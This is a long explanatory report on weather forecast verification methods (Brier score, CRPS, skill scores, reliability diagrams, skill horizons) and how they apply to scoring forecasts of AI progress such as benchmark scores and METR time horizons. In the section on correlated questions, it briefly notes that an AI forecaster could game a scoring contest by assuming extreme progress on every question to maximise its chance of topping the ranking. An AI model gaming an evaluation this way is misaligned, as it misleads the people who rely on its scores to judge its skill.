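# Scoring AI progress forecasts with the methods of weather forecast verification

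## How meteorologists measure whether a forecast is any good

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of past forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists have practised it since the nineteenth century and now share a standard set of tools. They compare forecasts with naive ones that need no insight, check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and measure how quality falls as forecasts look further ahead.

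Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are now common enough to deserve the same checks as weather forecasts. Researchers, forecasting platforms and companies publish predictions of when AI systems will pass some test or how fast a measure of their ability will rise, and the dates on many of those predictions have passed. No published study appears to have applied the full set of weather verification methods to them, so this report does much of its scoring from published numbers. It labels the resulting figures "own calculation" and gives the inputs beside them.

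### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts. Twice a day he predicted whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. According to the US National Weather Service's history *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which predicted tornadoes. Finley claimed very high accuracy, and 96.6% of his forecasts were correct.

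| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Critics pointed this out within months, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) calls the exchange a signal event in the history of verification. The geologist G. K. Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts, most of which were easy. He divided the 28 correct tornado forecasts by the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gave Finley a score of 23%.

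Yet Finley's forecasts did show skill. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a rescoring by an Australian weather research centre, finds a 36% improvement over random chance. It also finds that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher when Finley had forecast one than when he had not, a figure called the odds ratio. Always forecasting "no tornado" provides no such information, but it still gets a higher percentage correct. Percentage correct is therefore a poor measure for rare events, and a better one has to separate the forecaster's knowledge from the easiness of the questions.

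### Scores for probabilities

Finley answered only yes or no. Most forecasters now state probabilities, and a single probability is hard to mark: if someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Over a set of forecasts the problem eases. For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

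BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability in forecast i and oᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the differences gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but states f. Her expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is smallest when f equals p. If the score used absolute differences instead, the expected penalty would be a straight line in f, and a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would do best to state 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when a forecaster can expect her best result only by stating what she believes.

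Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and give a whole distribution for it. The counterpart of the Brier score is then the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less. H(x) is 0 when x is below the observed value and 1 otherwise. At any threshold x, the squared difference between F(x) and H(x) is the Brier score for the question "will the value be x or less?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It has the same units as the quantity, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

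The CRPS, for which lower is better, rewards a narrow forecast when it is right and penalizes it heavily when it is wrong. If the observed temperature is 15°C, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 10 to 20°C scores 0.83°C, and one that spreads it evenly from 14 to 16°C scores 0.17°C. An equally narrow forecast from 18 to 20°C scores 3.67°C, which is worse than the 3°C that a single-value forecast of 18°C would score.

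### Baselines and skill

Neither score means much alone. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. A forecaster who gave a 1.8% chance of a tornado on each of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have scored 0.018, close to perfect, while knowing only how often tornadoes happen (own calculation: 51/2,803 × 2,752/2,803).

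Meteorologists therefore compare each score with that of a naive baseline, which they call a reference forecast. The comparison gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − S/S_ref

A skill score measures the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed. It equals 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the forecaster's score and S_ref is the baseline's, for any score on which perfection is 0. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and below 0 is worse than the baseline.

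Meteorologists mostly compare forecasts with two baselines, climatology and persistence. Climatology always forecasts the long-run frequency or distribution of outcomes for the place and season, which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate. Persistence forecasts that the latest observed value will not change. Which is harder to beat depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Today's temperature predicts tomorrow's well but the temperature in three weeks poorly. In a series with a stable mean and variance, the mean squared error of persistence is 2(1 − r) times the variance, where r is the correlation between values that far apart. The mean squared error of always forecasting the climatological mean equals the variance. Persistence is therefore harder to beat while r is above one half, and climatology is once r falls below that.

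Ten invented days of rain forecasts show the arithmetic:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rain = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218. It rained on half the days. If half is also the long-run frequency, a climatology forecast would have been 50% every day and scored 0.25, so the forecaster's skill against it is 1 − 0.218/0.25, or about 0.13. If the day before the series began was wet, a persistence forecast would have been wrong on days 4, 6 and 8 and scored 0.30. Against that baseline, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.27, about twice as high. A skill score is therefore close to meaningless unless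 its baseline is named. Choosing a baseline takes more care for AI than for rain, because most quantities in AI have a strong trend.

### Taking the Brier score apart

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Group k contains nₖ forecasts, all with probability fₖ, and the event happened in a fraction ōₖ of them. Over all N forecasts it happened in a fraction ō. Then:

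- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ (fₖ − ōₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (ōₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability, which forecasters outside meteorology usually call calibration, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Its term in the formula measures disagreement, so a low value is good. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not, and a high value is good. (On forecasting sites, the "resolution" of a question means settling its answer.) Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and it peaks at 0.25 when the event happens half the time.

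Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive the formula in a few steps in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. Within a group, the mean of the squared errors equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The mean error is fₖ − ōₖ, whose square gives the reliability term. Since every forecast in the group has the same probability, all the variance comes from the outcomes. The average variance of outcomes within groups equals the total variance of outcomes, ō(1 − ō), minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution.

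For the ten days of rain forecasts there are three groups:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | (fₖ − ōₖ)² | (ōₖ − ō)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |

Weighting each row by its number of days gives a reliability term of 0.018 and a resolution of 0.050. Uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.018 − 0.050 + 0.25 = 0.218, as before. The skill against climatology is (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, which is 0.032/0.25, or 0.13, also as before. Good calibration alone gives zero skill, because a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly reliable but has no resolution.

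*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) gives a more intuitive way to read these terms. If each stated probability is replaced with how often the event happened when that probability was given, 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25%, and the recalibrated forecasts score 0.200. The reliability term is how much worse the original forecasts scored than the recalibrated ones (0.218 − 0.200), and the resolution term is how much better the recalibrated forecasts scored than climatology (0.25 − 0.200).

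Finley's poor score came mostly from poor reliability. He could tell dangerous days from safe ones, but had no way to say how dangerous they were. Treating his "tornado" as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0% gives him a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.018 for climatology, a skill of about −0.9. But tornadoes followed only 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Had he stated those percentages, he would have scored 0.015, a skill of about +0.14 (own calculation from the table of his forecasts). The +0.14 slightly overstates his skill, because the percentages are known only in hindsight.

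Murphy's three terms add up to exactly the Brier score only if all the forecasts in each group state the same probability. Analysts often pool forecasts into bins, such as everything between 60% and 70%, and variation within the bins then adds two small terms. Stephenson and colleagues tested the effect of binning on 4,928 forecasts of whether Pacific sea temperatures would be above normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with very few bins the sum of Murphy's three terms was up to 25% higher.

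### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows the same grouping as a picture. Meteorologists sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, then plot how often the event happened in each bin on the vertical axis against the forecast probability on the horizontal axis. A perfectly reliable forecaster's points follow the diagonal. A good diagram also shows the number of forecasts in each bin, usually as a small histogram.

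A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster said, and a point above it means the event happened more often. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) user guide, *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, describes a common pattern in which the points slope less steeply than the diagonal and cross it near the base rate. Such forecasts are overconfident at both low and high probabilities. The ten rain forecasts show this pattern, since the forecaster said 10%, 50% and 90%, and it rained 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. If the points formed a horizontal line, the forecasts would have no resolution, because the event would be equally frequent whatever the forecast.

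A point off the diagonal still improves the skill score if its bin's observed frequency is closer to the stated probability than to the base rate. Analysts often mark this limit with a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the base rate.

Luck also affects how far a point strays. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster says 80% on five occasions. The observed frequency can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and the chance that it is 80% is 41%. In general, the observed frequency in a bin of n forecasts scatters around the true probability p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 80%, that is 18 percentage points for five forecasts and under 2 points for five hundred.

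Consistency bars show on the reliability diagram how much scatter to expect from chance. For each bin, the analyst draws a vertical bar around the diagonal covering the range where a perfectly reliable forecaster's point would fall, say, 90% of the time. A point inside its bar is not evidence of miscalibration. For 400 forecasts of a 90% chance, the bar runs from about 87.5% to 92.5%. For the four such forecasts in the rain example, it runs from 50% to 100%, so the observed 75% is well inside. Chance also inflates the reliability term. A perfectly reliable forecaster who issued the same ten probabilities would on average have a reliability term of 0.043, more than twice the 0.018 in the example, so ten days are too few to tell whether this forecaster is overconfident.

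One ECMWF diagram covers three months of rainfall forecasts made six days ahead. When the forecasts gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm of rain, that much fell only 60% of the time. When they gave a 90% chance of more than 20 mm, that much fell 80% of the time. According to the guide, the first figure deserves some confidence because there were forecasts across the whole range of probabilities, but the second deserves very little because so few forecasts of heavy rain reached 90%.

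### Lead time and the forecast skill horizon

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the date it refers to. To see how skill depends on lead time, meteorologists group forecasts made one day ahead, two days ahead, and so on, score each group against a baseline, and plot the results. They use the curve to see how fast skill falls as lead time increases.

Forecasting centres often reduce the curve to a single number of days. For example, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports the lead time at which CRPS skill against climatology drops below 25% for temperature about 1.5 km up, and below 10% for rainfall. ECMWF chose the rainfall threshold so that the lead time would be about seven days. Stating quality in days also makes it easy to compare centres. On one such measure of large-scale flow, ECMWF's physics-based forecast leads those of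 other centres by about a third of a day.

A less arbitrary cutoff is the point where skill reaches zero. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) defines this horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops being more skilful than climatology. The paper uses ensemble forecasts, which are sets of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the runs gives the probability distribution. At long range, an ensemble works better than a single run because it can still provide a little information after the single run's error has exceeded that of the climatological mean.

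They used ECMWF forecasts from 107 start dates, every Monday and Thursday from July 2012 to July 2013. Each forecast had 51 members and ran for 32 days. Before scoring, they removed the model's systematic error, which they estimated from 500 model runs for the same time of year in the previous 20 years. The climatological baseline was an ensemble of 100 sequences of past weather from the same seasons. At each lead time, they averaged the CRPS of the forecasts and of the baseline over the region and all start dates. The horizon was the lead time at which the forecasts' advantage over the baseline was no longer significant at the 99% level.

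For instantaneous values at single grid points, the horizon came out at about 16 to 23 days. Averages over time or over large areas stayed predictable for longer, though by very different amounts:

| Horizon in days | Local, instantaneous | Local, 8-day mean | Smoothed to about 3,000 km, instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 1.5 km, northern extratropics | 23 | over 28 | over 32 |
| Temperature at 1.5 km, southern extratropics | 16.5 | 25 | 23 |
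| East–west wind at 1.5 km, northern extratropics | 17 | 23 | 27.5 |
| East–west wind at 1.5 km, southern extratropics | 15.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Temperature at 12 km, tropics | 19.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

An "over" entry means the forecasts still had skill when they ended. Across all fields, Buizza and Leutbecher found that skill lasted roughly half a day longer for each day of averaging. Part of this gain is an artefact, since an eight-day mean centred on day 20 includes days 16 to 19, which are easier to forecast, but they checked and found a real gain beyond that. Their results extend the older belief, which goes back to Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, that weather can be predicted only about two weeks ahead.

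A horizon of this kind depends on the forecast, the baseline and the sample. Without the correction for systematic error, the horizon for tropical temperature at 1.5 km fell from 22 days to 12.5. A smaller sample also shortens the horizon, because the error margins are wider and the forecast fails the test sooner. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface in the southern extratropics, a standard measure of large-scale flow, the horizon was 19 days with all 107 start dates and 16.5 days with 28 dates spread over the year. The definition also counts any skill above zero, however small, and Buizza and Leutbecher concede that few users could exploit the skill in the last few days of the horizon.

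Any quantity with a trend poses a further difficulty. Because the climate is warming, a climatology drawn from the past 20 years is slightly out of date. A forecaster who got only the warming right could beat it at very long lead times without predicting any weather. One suggested remedy is to draw the climatology from the years on either side of the one being forecast, leaving that year out.

### Why this works for weather

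These methods owe much of their power to the number of forecasts. ECMWF issues new ones every day and can check each at thousands of points around the globe. Neighbouring points and successive days share the same weather, so the effective sample is smaller than the raw count. Careful studies allow for this, and the sample is still large enough to detect small changes. ECMWF tested its November 2024 model upgrade on more than 400 ensemble forecasts and more than 1,000 single ones. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier put the improvement at several percent in the medium range outside the tropics, and call it the largest in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. Even with this much data, they describe the trend in skill three and four weeks ahead, near the limit of predictability, as only marginally significant.

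Stable measurement matters as much. A thermometer reading means the same thing this year as last, and international agreements set in advance the rules for comparing forecasts with readings. But forecasts can still be checked against different references, and the choice can change which centre scores best. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's two-day forecasts of tropical wind at 1.5 km do not lead when each centre checks its forecasts against its own analysis of the weather, but have the smallest overall error when every centre checks against weather balloons.

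Some years are also easier to forecast than others. ECMWF's six-day forecasts of large-scale flow recently had their lowest errors on record in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, persistence forecasts, which assume the weather stays the same, had also improved slightly, so easier weather probably contributed to the gain. Persistence forecasts had got worse in the northern hemisphere, which makes the gain there more convincing. To separate better forecasting from easier weather, ECMWF also runs forecasts with ERA5, an older system that it keeps unchanged, and reports how much better the current model performs.

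Meteorologists also use hindcasts, which ECMWF calls reforecasts. A hindcast runs a fixed model on past dates, using only the information available at the start of each run. This lets a centre test today's model on decades of past weather. ECMWF's seasonal system has hindcasts for every year from 1981 to 2016, and Haiden and colleagues rely on hindcasts to assess forecasts several weeks ahead, where a single year of live forecasts is too noisy to show a trend. Hindcast scores still need careful interpretation. For example, measured skill three weeks ahead jumped in 2020–21, mainly because ECMWF had switched to better data for starting the hindcasts.

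Meteorologists can rerun a weather model for 1995 without giving it data on how 1995 turned out. Most forecasts about AI come from people, who get only one attempt at each date because they can't set aside what they know about the outcome.

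## What has to be decided before an AI forecast can be scored

A skill score needs a baseline, an observed outcome, enough forecasts to rule out luck, and a rule for combining them. Weather centres have agreed on most of these, but people who score AI forecasts still have to choose. Someone who chooses after seeing the outcomes can make the same forecaster look skilled or unskilled.

### A baseline for things that rise

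Most measures of AI go up, including scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), which rise as developers release new models. Persistence, the forecast of no change, is then easy to beat, because a forecast of modest improvement will usually do better. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, measure skill against the best naive prediction, which for a rising measure is some continued rise.

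A warming climate makes it easier for seasonal temperature forecasts to beat a baseline of past averages. This is part of the reason Barnston and colleagues (2010) found more skill in seasonal forecasts of temperature than of rainfall. The problem is larger for AI, where a trend baseline, which continues the recent rate of change, is a harder and more useful test.

The rate of change depends on the scale. Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark rose from 20% to 40% in a year. There are at least three ways to continue that trend:

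| Scale | What stays constant | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The score gains 20 points a year | 60% | 80% |
| Logarithmic | The score doubles every year | 80% | 160% |
| Logit | The odds of success grow 2.67-fold a year | 64% | 83% |

The logit of a score p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and a score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so the odds are 2.67 times as high at 40%. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a percentage, so it never passes 100%, whereas the logarithmic trend reaches an impossible 160% within two years.

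Suppose a forecaster predicted 70% for the next year and the best model scored 66%. Her error is 4 points, compared with 26 for persistence, 14 for the logarithmic trend, 6 for the linear trend and 2 for the logit trend. Her skill is therefore 0.85, 0.71, 0.33 or −1, depending on the baseline.

The logit scale is a sensible default for scores with a ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumes the corresponding S-shaped curve to forecast scores on three benchmarks of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research.

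Other measures have no ceiling. The best known is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures capability, not how far ahead anyone can forecast. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons of 12 leading models very well (R² of at least 0.96), while a linear trend fitted poorly. They also point out that the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like exponential growth, so nobody can tell from early data when a plateau will come.

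Even on a logarithmic scale, equal gains in time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted to models whose horizons were growing through the 2-to-30-minute range could set too high a baseline for later models.

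Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI capability is the right one. He notes that if hours of time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. His objection is serious for claims about whether AI is speeding up, but it matters less for scoring, because a baseline only has to predict a published number well.

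Another option is to merge many benchmarks into one index, so that new tests can take over as models reach the top scores on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which would add 1.65 units by October 2028. The index removes the ceiling, but Lewis objects that its units depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve.

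Before the outcome is known, the scorer can reasonably pick the scale whose trend would have best predicted earlier values at the same lead time. If two scales do about equally well, the scorer can report skill against both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and misses breakthroughs and plateaus, and all of these baselines share that weakness. A forecaster who foresees a change in the trend can therefore earn a high score against them.

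### Which observation counts

According to JWGFVR, meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, which is safe when those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. In AI, observation errors can be as large as forecast errors. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which would include forecasts of both 6 hours and 60 hours.

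Analysts' choices also affect estimates of a model's time horizon. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Excluding publicly available tasks would have lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over 7 hours. METR suspects that this second drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

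In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited how well the public record supports forecasts of AI progress. The sample ends on August 12, 2026, and covers 62 selected systems and 12 benchmark versions, not every release. The audit found several problems that directly affect scoring.

Missing data limits which forecasts can be scored. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR 50% time horizon and a published estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. If someone forecast that ten times the compute would triple the time horizon, a scorer could test that relationship on at most seven systems, all from a short period. For the closed systems of 2026, the scorer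 would have to build a trend baseline from release dates instead of compute.

Changes to the tests can also change a forecast's score. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its measurements with version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of 160 minutes for GPT-5 would have been 16% too high on the old version and 25% too low on the new one (own calculation).

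Costa plotted the horizons of seven systems on version 1.1 against their horizons on version 1.0, with both axes logarithmic, and found a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would leave growth rates unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a fourfold rise on version 1.0 becomes about a 5.3-fold rise on version 1.1 (own calculation, 4 to the power 1.206). A forecaster who correctly predicted growth on the old version would therefore appear too cautious on the new one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true distortion could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

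The choice of scale matters again when one benchmark replaces another. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on the linear scale and 1.98 on the logarithmic scale. On the logit scale, the new exam looks like a uniformly harder version of the old one, but on the other two it appears to widen the differences between models. Because MMLU-Pro also changed the content and the number of answer options, Costa treats the comparison as a stress test, not a way to convert scores.

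Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73.2%, came from METR's version 1.1. This is as concentrated as having 1.85 equally represented sources. If something in METR's method makes horizons too long, it probably does so for many models at once, and averaging over more forecasts will not remove the error. Everyone who had predicted fast progress would then look more accurate than they were. The percentage partly reflects Costa's choice of systems for a study of compute and capability, but METR's role in AI forecasting is large by any measure.

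Growth rates may be safer to score than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But those checks used the same tasks, and when METR changed the tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

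The kind of work matters even more than the version of the test. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A forecast that AI will "do day-long tasks" could be early or late by years depending on which of these horizons the scorer uses.

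A forecast should name the test, its version and the date of the reading. Even that may not be enough, since a test can become unreliable before the forecast comes due. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who made a forecast in January about time horizons at the end of the year now needs a rule for which set of tasks counts.

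### How many independent forecasts there are

Twenty questions about AI in one year test a forecaster less than twenty unrelated questions would, because the answers have causes in common. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together, and a shortage of chips can hold them all back. Someone who misjudges the pace of progress will tend to be wrong on all twenty in the same direction.

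A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent errors whose average would be equally uncertain:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. More questions barely help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ:

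| Questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose a forecaster beats a baseline by an average of 0.10 in Brier score over 20 questions, and her advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the questions are independent, the standard error is 0.045 and her lead is more than twice that. If her advantages on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.145 and her lead could easily be luck.

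The relevant correlation is between the forecaster's advantages over the baseline on different questions. A surprise that hurts her and the baseline equally cancels out, so this correlation can be lower than the one between her raw errors. But if she expects faster progress than the trend, she will gain or lose against the baseline on most questions at once. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Estimating the real one would require forecasts from many separate periods, and almost none exist for AI.

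When many questions depend on the same cause, scoring also rewards bold guesses about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, most of which depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results, while one who assumed a winner would have about an even chance of an excellent score. The paper also quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. An AI forecaster could do the same by assuming very fast or very slow progress on every question, so the top scorer in a single year is probably less skilled than the score suggests.

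Spreading questions over time helps much more than adding more about the same period. If the correlation between questions is 0.5 within a year and zero between years, fifty questions about one year give about as much information as two independent ones, while ten questions in each of five years give about as much as nine. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

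Scorers can also reduce the weight of related questions. METR does this with its tasks, which fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It also resamples whole families when it computes confidence intervals. A scorer could treat questions about the same benchmark or company as a family.

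### Mixing questions with different base rates

Pooling forecasts into a single score can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful, as Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill*. This matters for AI forecasts because so few are independent that scorers may want to pool them all.

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two islands where the best anyone can do to forecast the weather is to know each island's climate. Temperatures vary around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. They drew forecasts for 40,000 days at random from each island's climate, so the skill should have been zero. But when they pooled the islands, the Brier skill score was positive and rose with α. When α is 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the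 apparent skill is about 0.46 (own calculation).

The same thing can happen with questions about AI. Suppose 50 questions ask whether some benchmark record will be broken within a year, which happens 90% of the time, and 50 ask about events that happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these two frequencies answers 90% to every question in the first group and 10% to every question in the second.

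| | Her Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record questions, baseline 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rare-event questions, baseline 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All questions, baseline 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The pooled baseline assigns a probability of 50% to every question, including those with an obvious answer. A forecaster scored against it gets credit for telling the groups of questions apart, as a weather forecaster would for knowing that deserts are dry.

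The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 winters of U.S. forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain, using a score that discounts hits due to chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored places with similar rainfall together and then averaged the results.

One fair objection to applying this to AI is that each island has a long climate record that anyone can look up, while most AI events have none. Someone who recognized in advance that AI systems would keep setting new records may therefore have shown real insight. Base rates calculated after the outcomes are known can also be unfair to forecasters. If all five events in a group happen, a baseline of 100% scores perfectly and nobody can beat it. The fairest course is to define the groups before the outcomes are known and take their base rates from earlier questions.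 If there are no earlier questions, it is better to report the pooled score with a warning than to invent a base rate.

A scorer must also choose how to average across groups of questions. Hamill and Juras describe two corrections. The scorer can give the baseline a separate base rate for each group and then compute one overall skill score, or compute skill within each group and average the results. An example from Paleka and colleagues shows that the two methods can rank forecasters differently. Half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. One forecaster is perfect on the 5% questions but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions. Another improves the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 but does no better than the base rate on the 5% questions. Their skills are 0.16 and 0.34 with one overall score, but 0.50 and 0.20 with the average over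 groups (own calculation). An overall score gives little weight to rare events, although in AI those may be the ones people care about most.

Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example as the temperature being above the local median. For AI forecasts, the event could be a measure ending up above its trend. If the trend baseline is well centred, this happens about half the time, whatever the benchmark. Finally, they recommend a check that takes almost no work, which is to run the baseline itself through the procedure before scoring anyone and confirm that its skill comes out as zero.

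### What each form of forecast allows

Probabilities for yes-or-no questions allow the widest range of analysis. A scorer can compute Brier scores and skill, draw a reliability diagram and separate reliability from resolution, if there are enough questions. The main danger is that a question is settled wrongly. If an event happened but the record says it did not, a forecast of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of settling questions.

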